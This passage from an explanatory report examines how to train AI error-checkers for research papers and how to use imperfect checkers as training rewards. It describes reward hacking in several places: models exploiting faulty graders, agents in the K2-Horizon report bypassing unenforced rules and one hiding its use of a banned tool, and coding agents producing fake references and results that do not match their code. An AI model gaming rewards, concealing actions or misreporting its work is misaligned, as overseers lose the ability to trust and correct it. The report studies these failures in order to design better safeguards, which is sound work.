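To train a checker, a developer needs papers with known errors, and the easiest way to get them is to plant the errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 13,179 errors for FLAWS, though filters removed most of them. Xi and colleagues had the models return the altered passage, the original passage and an explanation of each error. A training program could use the altered passage to check whether a flag is in the right place, the original as the correction, and the explanation as evidence that the passage is wrong. FLAWS is a benchmark, though, so this use is untested.

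Training would also need a different filter from the one in FLAWS, which makes its test hard by discarding errors that the planting model could find. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts find the error or all miss it, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that paper, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. The most useful planted errors are therefore the ones that the model being trained finds some of the time.

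A checker trained on errors planted by a model might learn to detect the kinds of errors that model plants instead of the mistakes scientists make. Errors that authors have admitted avoid this problem, but a careful search by Son and colleagues found only 91. Retractions are plentiful but provide too little information about errors.

Peer review offers far more material. Many AI conferences publish reviewers' criticisms and the authors' replies, called rebuttals. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matched about 40,000 criticisms with their rebuttals, using 15,819 papers from three conferences.

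ActReview uses authors' replies to reviewers to work out how to fix the problems that reviewers raise. If a reviewer complains of weak evidence and the authors respond with a new experiment, GPT-5.4 rewrites the criticism to recommend such an experiment and specify where to put it. A model trained on these rewritten criticisms learns to give advice that authors can act on. The data do not record whether the original criticism was right, although a reply could also be used to judge that.

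Authors' replies to criticism would be difficult to use as verdicts. Authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to dispute a correct criticism, and to run an experiment they consider pointless. An admission that the sign in a particular equation is wrong would be good evidence of an error, but a promise to clarify the discussion would not.

ActReview also leaves out two kinds of example that a checker needs. It concentrates on weaknesses that authors could fix, so a model trained on it learns little about irreparable flaws in method. It also has no examples of papers that lack the weakness in question, so the model isn't trained to report that nothing is wrong. When Ma and colleagues tested the model on 360 such cases, it correctly made no criticism in 78.3% of them and raised a false alarm in the rest.

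The remaining source of labels is a second-stage check on the checker's flags. Any paper can then supply training examples, because nobody needs to know its errors in advance, but the labels are only as accurate as the second check.

Automatic checks can be poor even when the correct answer is on file. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions from three public-source benchmarks that a strong model had failed on every attempt. In 148 of 152 cases, the grading program or the question was at fault. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer on file was √6P/18, which is equal. These questions were the most likely to have bad labels, so the error rate doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole, but a model trained on these questions would have lost reward mostly for correct physics.

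### Rewarding a checker of proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a checker with a second-stage check. The researchers collected 17,503 competition proof problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound but with minor errors or missing details, and 0 if fatally flawed.

The checker reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds and gives a score. If the mathematicians' score is s and the checker's is s′, the checker earns

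R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The first term of the reward is 1 if the model's score matches the mathematicians' score and 0.5 if it is half a point away. The second term, R_format, is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole. A checker that gives a faulty proof a 0 earns full reward even if it has invented the error it describes. Shao and colleagues closed it with a "meta-verifier", a second model that reads the checker's analysis and judges whether the issues exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses to provide its training data. The checker's reward then became

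R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating, from 0 to 1. Because the terms multiply, the right score backed by an invented error earns nothing.

After this change, the meta-verifier's average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the checker for high ratings from this same meta-verifier, so part of the increase may come from fitting its particular preferences. The ratings also apply to whole analyses rather than single flags, so 0.96 does not mean that 96% of the flagged errors are real.

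In later rounds, the two models labelled new proofs themselves. The checker analysed each proof several times. The meta-verifier then checked each analysis that reported a problem several times, and the majority result decided whether the analysis was confirmed. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If none of the reported problems were confirmed, it received a 1. The remaining proofs were sent to a mathematician or discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

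A low score from this procedure is based on a particular error that another model confirmed, but a 1 means only that the search found no error. Repeating the search helps a great deal if the checker has some chance of finding the error. If a single analysis finds an error 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about once in 850 proofs (0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0012). But the checker will miss an error it can't recognise however many times it looks, and the proof will enter the training data as rigorous.

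### Rewarding the writer of proofs

Shao and colleagues then used the checker to train a producer, a model that writes proofs. The simplest reward would be the checker's score for the proof, R_Y. But they noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

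R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z is the reward the checker itself would earn for that assessment. It equals R_score multiplied by R_meta, where R_score is calculated with the checker's score as the right answer. The table assumes the correct layout and a full R_meta of 1.

| Checker's score for the proof | Producer's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
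| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A producer that can't solve a problem does better by admitting it than by bluffing, and better still by finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes.

Mathematicians graded the finished model's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of this search.

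The search depends on finding errors, since the model uses the analyses to decide which proofs to keep and what to repair. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. A model that reports its own errors accurately would be useful in research even if it couldn't fix them.

### What proofs have that empirical papers lack

A competition proof contains everything needed to judge it. DeepSeek's grading instructions enforce this by withholding full marks from any solution that cites a result from another paper without proving it. No empirical paper could meet that standard. The kitchenware paper, for instance, relied on another study for its exposure formula.

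The problem is also fixed in advance, so a producer can't earn a high score by proving something easier, whereas a researcher chooses what to claim. Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, so their scores give the checker a consistent target. Experts who disagree about whether an experiment used the right measure would give the checker contradictory scores.

The method should therefore transfer best to the parts of a paper that resemble a proof, such as derivations, calculations and statements that must be consistent with each other. Even in these parts, a research paper may be long and skip steps that its readers would find obvious, and a checker trained on competition proofs would mark the skipped steps as gaps.

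### Training runs on research papers

Two training runs have come close to rewarding error detection in papers. ActReview first taught a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to imitate its rewritten criticisms, then used rewards to improve the model further. GPT-5.4 wrote a scoring guide for each training example, listing what a good response should contain. The Qwen model then wrote eight responses per example, and each earned reward for meeting the guide.

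Training with separate guides raised the model's criticisms from 62.1 to 68.5 on technical accuracy, as rated by GPT-5.4. With one general guide for all examples, the score was 60.0. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the guides and awarded much of the reward, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 rates highly.

The human evaluation showed more modest results. In direct comparisons, people rated its criticisms about as technically accurate as those of GPT-5.1. In a separate test on 175 examples from newer papers, 28% of its responses contained a technical error, and 6.3% contained a severe one. Those rates were no worse than the other systems', but if such responses were used as labels, more than a quarter would contain a mistake.

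ReviewRL, the reviewing system by Zeng and colleagues, works on whole papers. Part of its reward depends on how close its rating s′ comes to the human reviewers' average s:

R = exp(−(s − s′)² / 2σ²)

This reward equals 1 when the ratings match exactly and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded only the rating, the model wrote generic reviews with little analysis. DeepSeek's first reward had a similar weakness, because it also gave credit for the right score regardless of the reasons given.

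DeepSeek responded by checking the reasons. ReviewRL instead adds a judge model, which gives 1 if it rates the new review above a reference review and 0 otherwise. The judge considers factual accuracy and five other qualities, including clarity and level of detail, so a clear and detailed review could score 1 even if it reports an error that isn't in the paper.

| Training run | Material | What earns reward | What confirms a reported error |
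|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Competition proofs | The right score, for reasons that hold up | A model trained for the purpose |
| ActReview | Criticisms of AI papers | A response that fits a guide written for that criticism | Nothing separate |
| ReviewRL | Whole AI papers | A rating near the human average and a review that the judge prefers | Nothing separate |

The proposal to reward a checker for each confirmed flag in an empirical paper combines the reward from the first row with the material from the third. DeepSeek has shown that such a reward can work, and ReviewRL has shown that a model can be trained on whole papers. Neither run shows that the combination would work, and the combination needs a second-stage check for empirical claims that is as dependable as DeepSeek's check for proofs.

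### An imperfect checker as a reward

The other proposal is to use the checker to train a producer of research. Suppose that the producer receives 1 for a piece of work that the checker doesn't flag and 0 for one that it does. If the checker's recall is 60%, flawed work escapes a flag 40% of the time and earns 0.4 on average. If its false-alarm rate is 20%, sound work earns 0.8. The difference is

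(1 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

The average reward for sound work exceeds that for flawed work by the checker's recall minus its false-alarm rate, a difference statisticians call Youden's index. With a perfect checker, this difference would be 1.

This formula doesn't include precision. The hypothetical checker at the start of this report, with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, was wrong in two flags out of three. Used as a reward for single statements, it would still give correct ones an advantage of 0.55. Most of its penalties would fall on correct statements, but it would penalize a much smaller share of them than of incorrect ones. A training procedure can manage with lower precision than a reader who has to check every flag, because it averages over thousands of attempts.

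In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how a reward from an imperfect checker affects a whole training run, assuming that the checker's mistakes are random except that their rate depends on whether the work is sound. If the checker passes sound work even slightly more often than flawed work, flawed work gradually disappears. If it passes both equally often, the producer learns nothing, and if it passes flawed work more often, the producer learns to prefer flawed work. Their experiments training a small model to write Python programs showed the same reversal.

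The difference is negative only if the checker flags sound work more often than flawed work. This seems unlikely across all fields, but it could happen in a specialised field where the checker misreads the notation and knows too little to spot real errors.

Under this theory, a noisy reward reaches the same result as a clean one, but more slowly. Late in training with a perfect checker, doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining flawed work to about a quarter. If the checker also raises false alarms, doubling the steps only halves that work, because sound work keeps losing reward at random.

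Experiments with a limited number of steps partly support this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write programs while deliberately corrupting the test results used as its reward. When the reward accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 5% of correct ones, the model's best average test score was 0.892. With rates of 40% and 15%, close to those in the example above, it was 0.896. With both rates at 50%, which makes the reward unrelated to correctness, it was 0.781. Each setting had only one or two runs, so the small differences mean little.

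Incorrect rewards harm some models more than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. At that level, the average reward is still 0.4 higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so in theory the reversals should only have slowed its training.

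The survey also reports that missed errors lowered the model's score more than false alarms did in Rad and colleagues' experiments. With the difference fixed at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most mistakes were wrong programs that passed and 16.0 when most were correct programs that failed. It scored 20.8 after clean training.

### One reward for a whole paper

The rates in these calculations must apply to the unit that receives the reward. A checker can have a low false-alarm rate for single statements and still flag nearly every paper. Suppose a paper has 200 statements and a checker with a recall of 60% judges each one independently.

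| False-alarm rate per statement | Chance that a sound paper gets no flag | Chance that a paper with two errors gets no flag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 13.1% | 0.69 |

If only 1% of the producer's papers earn a reward, many groups of attempts will contain no rewarded paper, and the producer will learn nothing from them. The GPT-5 Correctness Checker flagged 99.2% of the papers it checked, so a reward for unflagged papers would have the same problem.

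A second-stage check that removed nine in ten false flags and kept all the true ones would move the checker from the top row to the bottom row. If the check also discarded one in five true flags, the difference would be 0.60, still more than five times the difference without the check, so the extra step is worth some lost recall.

A developer could also subtract a little reward for each flag instead of withholding all of it after the first. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a sound paper would get 2.0 flags on average and a paper with two errors would get 3.2. The number of false flags varies from paper to paper by more than this difference, so comparing one pair of papers would often give the wrong result, but comparing averages over many papers would not. Weighting the flags by severity would also help if the severity ratings were reliable.

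### Errors that depend on the content

The reassuring results assume that the checker's mistakes are random. Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a producer can learn to exploit them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals using deliberately faulty reward programs. One version rejected correct answers that used a common formatting symbol. The model stopped using the symbol and then learned almost as well as with a perfect reward. Other versions accepted any answer containing a particular word, even if the answer was wrong, and did lasting damage to the model's learning.

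| Fault in the reward program | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

When a faulty reward favored the word "Certainly", the model began mostly correct answers with it and then stopped improving, because it already earned full reward. When the fault favored "python", the model began to write out code that nobody ran, followed by an arbitrary number, and lost the ability to do the sums. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the fault affected very few answers at the start, so a low initial error rate is little protection.

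A producer of research can work around a consistent false alarm. If a checker always misreads the letter Z, for example, the producer can use another letter. A kind of error that the checker always misses is more dangerous, because work containing it gets the same reward as sound work. If the error also makes papers easier to write or less likely to attract other flags, training will encourage it. How quickly that happens depends on how often the producer already makes the error, because training can only reinforce what the producer does at least occasionally.

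Similar failures occur without deliberate faults. In one experiment in the survey, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing them became stronger. If the invented checker's recall dropped from 60% to 17% and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, recall minus the false-alarm rate would fall from 0.4 to −0.03, and training would slightly favour flawed work.

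A recall figure measured before training may soon be out of date. DeepSeek dealt with this by retraining its checker in every round on proofs from the improved producer.

### How good does the judge have to be?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared real judges instead of adding artificial noise. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has a list of weighted criteria, and a judge model decides which the answer meets. For the medical questions, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. If the weights are 5, 3 and −4 and an answer meets the first and last criteria, it earns (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125.

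Of 52 judges screened, 12 were used in the training runs. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained models. On average, training with Gemma 4 26B, a free model, as the judge gave scores within about one point out of 100 of those from the best judge tested. Its grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the expensive models would have.

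A judge's agreement with the expensive models only roughly predicted how useful it was for training. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with them about equally well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, but training with Qwen3 8B lowered the scores. Qwen3 8B was grading its own answers, which may have contributed, though Plesner and colleagues did not establish the cause. LFM2 24B, a judge with much lower agreement, also made the smallest model worse.

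These tasks resemble only part of the work of checking research. The judge receives a list of what to look for and decides whether a fairly short answer contains it. That is similar to a second-stage check of whether a flag and its witness are valid, but much less similar to searching a long paper for errors that nobody has described. The study is therefore better evidence for using a cheap model to confirm flags than to find them. It also did not specifically test whether the trained models exploited their judges' weaknesses.

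An experiment with real research would need two safeguards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that even random rewards have produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark, through a side effect of the training algorithm. A producer that improved after losing reward for its errors might have improved anyway, so the experiment should include a second producer that receives its penalties at random. Experts should also count the errors in the finished papers without using the checker, because reward can rise without a matching improvement in the work. In one study of faulty program tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward during training rose by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate tests barely changed.

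## What does a reward for few detected errors leave out or distort?

A paper can be free of errors and still not be worth reading. If the kitchenware study had only listed the weights of its 203 products, a checker would probably have found nothing wrong. A reward that only counted errors would score that list above the real study, which got one estimate wrong twice but also found flame retardants in household goods.

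AI agents can already do competent research without being able to tell whether it is worth doing. *NeuriCo* describes a system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab whose agents review the literature, gather data, run experiments and analyse the results. The developers ran it 180 times on more than 60 machine learning ideas over 20 weeks of a weekly community competition. The agents summarised the literature well, chose data sensibly and reported honestly when an experiment found no effect, but the developers concluded that they "cannot judge research quality".

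The design may be partly responsible. According to its project page, ChicagoHAI's *NeuriCo* takes a title, a field and a hypothesis from a person and always proceeds to an experiment, creating synthetic data if no real data exist. An agent designed this way has little opportunity to decide that a hypothesis isn't worth testing.

Letting AI agents choose their own questions doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its questions and wrote five papers, with records that let others verify the results. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so the ratings are only suggestive.

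### Choosing a denominator

Suppose that paper A makes 10 safe claims, all correct, and paper B makes 100 claims, 2 of them wrong. The checker has a recall of 60% and flags 1% of correct claims. The expected numbers of flags are:

A: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

B: 2 × 0.6 + 98 × 0.01 = 2.18

If each flag subtracts a point, a blank page would score highest, and A would easily outscore B even though B contains 98 true claims and A only 10.

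Dividing flags by the number of claims gives A a rate of 1.0% and B a rate of 2.2%. A still scores better, but B can now close most of the gap without correcting anything. Adding 900 true but obvious claims to B would produce an expected 9 more false flags, for a total of 11.18 flags in 1,000 claims, or 1.1%.

A developer could instead give a point for each claim that a separate check confirms and subtract 10 for each flag. If that check confirms every true claim and no false ones, A scores 10 − 1 = 9 and B scores 98 − 21.8 = 76.2. B stays ahead unless the penalty exceeds about 42 points per flag (88 / 2.08). A penalty that high might be reasonable for claims about drug doses, but not for most research.

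| Score | Paper A | Paper B | Winner | An easy way to improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per paper | 0.1 | 2.18 | A | Make fewer claims |
| Flags per claim | 1.0% | 2.2% | A | Add obvious claims |
| Confirmed claims minus 10 per flag | 9 | 76.2 | B | Split one finding into many claims |

None of these scores measures how important a wrong claim is. If one of B's two wrong claims is its main result, its lead in the last row is little evidence that B is better. More training would not help either, because the average reward here is higher for the wrong behaviour.

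### Claiming less

The best evidence that such a reward makes models claim less comes from training them to answer factual questions. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer a reward of 1 if another model could verify every claim in it and 0 otherwise, and subtracted up to 0.2 if the answer had little detail. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, when the reward depended only on its final answers. The last column is the product of the other two.

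| Test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| Other factual questions | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 20.3 → 10.8 |

The answers became more accurate but contained fewer correct claims. In biographies, some of this drop came from refusals, which are better than invented facts. When the reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning, the number of correct claims per biography rose to 6.1 instead, though it still fell on the other two tests.

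The penalty for thin answers was too small to prevent this. Suppose each claim has an independent 98% chance of being right. An answer with 20 claims is entirely correct 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), so its average reward is 0.67. An answer with two claims is entirely correct 96% of the time, so its average reward is higher, about 0.76, even after the full 0.2 penalty.

A producer could also keep its claims but make them vaguer. If the kitchenware paper had said only that a cook's intake "could be considerable", nobody could have found the missing zero. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* reports a similar shift away from definite answers, though without any training. The benchmark tested five leading models on biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgments of novelty. In its pipelines, several agents propose, criticise and try to falsify claims to lower the false discovery rate,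 the share of accepted claims that are false.

The pipelines often avoided mistakes by answering "Uncertain", and as a result missed many more valid claims. In many conditions the false discovery rate was undefined, presumably because the models had accepted no claims. A score based on flags per claim would likewise be undefined for a blank page, which contains no claims.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too conservative, but GPT-5.4 labelled nearly every claim valid and had a false discovery rate of 75%. The models were judging claims rather than writing papers, so although the benchmark shows that adding critics can make some models withhold judgment, it doesn't show that a training reward would have the same effect on a model trained to write papers.

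In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code, each write 39 whole papers in computer science. All three agents then reviewed every paper on a ten-point scale, with access to the code and logs. The researchers also inspected every paper themselves.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
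|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Average review score | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

A reward for few errors would put Codex well ahead. But the reviewers gave Codex and Claude Code similar scores overall, rating Codex higher for integrity and Claude Code higher for novelty and significance. Codex often presented its papers as pilot studies, which left it with less to get wrong but also less evidence. Kimi Code did badly on every measure, so making more errors does not by itself lead to better research. Nobody trained these agents on the scores, so the comparison shows only which style of research the reward would favour.

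One remedy is to reward claims that are both true and relevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested this on long answers. When a model was rewarded only for the share of its claims that were supported, its answers won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for detail lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail reward with one for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, and the share of supported claims was 23.1 percentage points higher than the original model's.

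But relevance is harder to judge than truth. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated the method with a tenth of the training steps and did not reproduce its gains. In their run, the relevance term had little influence on the reward, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Two of the authors also checked a language model's relevance labels by hand. Where the two agreed with each other, the labels were correct for 99% of the claims the model kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward based on those labels would discard many useful claims along with the irrelevant ones.

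### Leaving out what a checker could test

The kitchenware paper would have contained neither of its errors if it had left out the exposure estimate, but readers would then have had no way to judge how dangerous the utensils were. A producer that loses reward for each error could likewise leave out a failed experiment, a weak comparison or a table of raw results. Models are poor at noticing omissions, so many of these would probably go undetected. This is a prediction that no training run seems to have tested.

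How much a checker can find depends on what it receives. Zhang and colleagues also used a reviewer that read only the manuscripts. It gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 it gave a representative mix of human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewers with access to the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower and Kimi Code's 0.86 lower. They were different reviewers with different instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. But finding the mismatches in 77% of Kimi Code's papers required comparing each paper with its files.

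The obvious remedy is to require every producer to disclose its data, its code and a log of every experiment it ran, including the failures. Producers sometimes can't do this because their data is private. Disclosure also gives the checker more material to flag. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an appendix of 200 correct statements gets two false flags on average, more than the 1.2 true flags that paper B gets for its two wrong claims. So the penalty for withholding an appendix has to be larger than the expected penalty for including one.

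Someone also has to check that the disclosures are complete. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes AI agents that bypassed rules in their instructions when the grading program didn't enforce them. One agent got around a ban on a tool by writing a small program to hide that it was using the tool. Enforcing a rule to report every run would require a log that the producer can't edit.

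### Shared blind spots

A checker may miss an error because it would have made the same one. The K2 team faced a version of this difficulty while building 9,220 scientific problems for training, each with a reference solution and a program that verifies answers. A model attempts each problem four times, and a problem it fails every time looks usefully hard.

Often the problem itself was broken. When the reference solution and the verifier derived the answer in the same way, they could share a mistake. The reference solution then passed the test, and every correct answer failed. The team calls these "concordant bugs" and reports that they were the leading cause of false scores of zero out of four.

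On another problem the verifier was right, and all four attempts made the same mistake of dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying when converting a quantity from GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹. If the verifier had been another copy of the model that made these attempts, it might well have made the same mistake and approved the answer. Self-critique has the same weakness. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models, without outside evidence, often endorsed their own flawed premises.

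A checker from a different model family should share fewer of the producer's mistakes. Pooling models has raised recall in tests, but it also adds false flags. Suppose two checkers each have a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they find 84% of the errors and flag about 2% of the correct claims. For paper B, that means 1.68 true flags and 1.95 false ones, so precision falls from 55% to 46%. If both models learned the same misconception from similar training text, recall will rise by less.

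Another approach is to test an answer without repeating its derivation. The K2 team trusts a hard problem only after an independent check in which the expected answer is substituted back into the original question. For example, one can check that x = 3 solves x² − x − 6 = 0 by calculating 9 − 3 − 6 = 0, without knowing how anyone found the 3.

*AutoMOOSE* (2026) uses physical laws in a similar way. The system simulates how the internal structure of materials changes, and a separate agent tests whether each result obeys those laws. The agent accepted 15 of 25 runs, and some of those it rejected had finished normally and produced plausible numbers. This kind of check doesn't depend on a better model, but it needs a law that the correct result must satisfy, and few claims in medicine or psychology have one.

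Developers can also test the checker itself. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, tested its verifiers on valid alternative solutions and deliberately defective ones, all prepared by people. A second person reviewed the labels before seeing the verifier's output. The verifiers accepted all 40 alternatives and rejected all 42 defective submissions. But the defective submissions were either empty or reported results without the files to support them, so the test gives little evidence about whether the verifiers catch subtler mistakes. Preparing realistic defects would take considerably more expert work.

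### Easy errors

Rewarding a checker for each confirmed flag creates a different problem, because trivial errors are easier to find and confirm than serious ones. Suppose that a checker gains a point for a real error and loses one for a false flag. It is right 95% of the time about misnumbered figures and 20% of the time about fatal gaps in proofs. The average reward for each kind of flag is:

Misnumbered figure: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9

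Gap in a proof: 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6

Training will teach this checker to report the figures and ignore the gaps. YesNoError's flags were mostly about writing even without such a reward.

A developer could weight the flags by severity. If a real gap earns w points, flagging a suspected gap has the same expected reward as flagging a misnumbered figure when 0.2w − 0.8 = 0.9, which gives w = 8.5. Experts will then have to examine five suspected gaps for every real one. The weight also rewards the checker for calling minor errors serious, so something other than the checker has to rate their severity. Those ratings are partly judgments of quality, which the developer hoped to avoid by rewarding error detection.

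### Audits and a separate judgment of value

People can look for all these distortions by auditing a sample of finished papers, as long as the results never enter the reward. Otherwise, training can start to fit the auditors' habits too. An audit can also show whether the automatic scores are too harsh or too lenient. Amatya and colleagues compared an automatic fact-checker's verdicts on 300 claims with those of two of the authors. Where the two people agreed, the program was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Used as a reward, it would have penalised many true claims.

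The two people agreed on only 78% of the claims, so an audit needs several judges and a way to settle disputes. It also needs a large enough sample. If a blind spot affects 2% of papers, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The auditors must then recognise the problem. *SciΠvot* (2026) points out that frequent human intervention limits how many projects one scientist can supervise, and audits take up the same scientist's time.

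Audits can reveal that a reward favours trivial work, but correcting the reward requires a measure of a paper's value. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recommends verifying correctness and scientific contribution separately. A developer could require papers to pass the error check, then reward those that pass according to a separate judgment of their value. Making fewer claims would then help a paper pass but would not further increase its reward.

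A paper shouldn't have to be free of flags to pass. Under that rule, paper A, with 10 true claims, would pass 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and paper B, with 98 true claims and 2 false ones, would pass only 6% of the time (0.4² × 0.99⁹⁸). It would be better to reject a paper only for confirmed substantive errors and let the producer correct them and resubmit. B could then keep its 98 true claims. But each resubmission requires another round of checking and gives the producer more information about what the checker can detect.

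The judgment of value is the weaker half of this arrangement. Zhang and colleagues gave their AI reviewer, which sees only the manuscript, 200 human-written papers from the same leading conference, half accepted and half rejected. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average than the rejected ones, but the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. A producer rewarded by that reviewer would get little information about what makes a paper good.

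Lenient reviews can also let a project continue with a flawed approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agent-written papers that experts rejected. Both relied on small synthetic data sets or hand-picked examples, but the AI reviews were milder than the experts', and the agents made only small revisions in response. The researchers think a harsher and more accurate verdict might have led the agents to change their approach.
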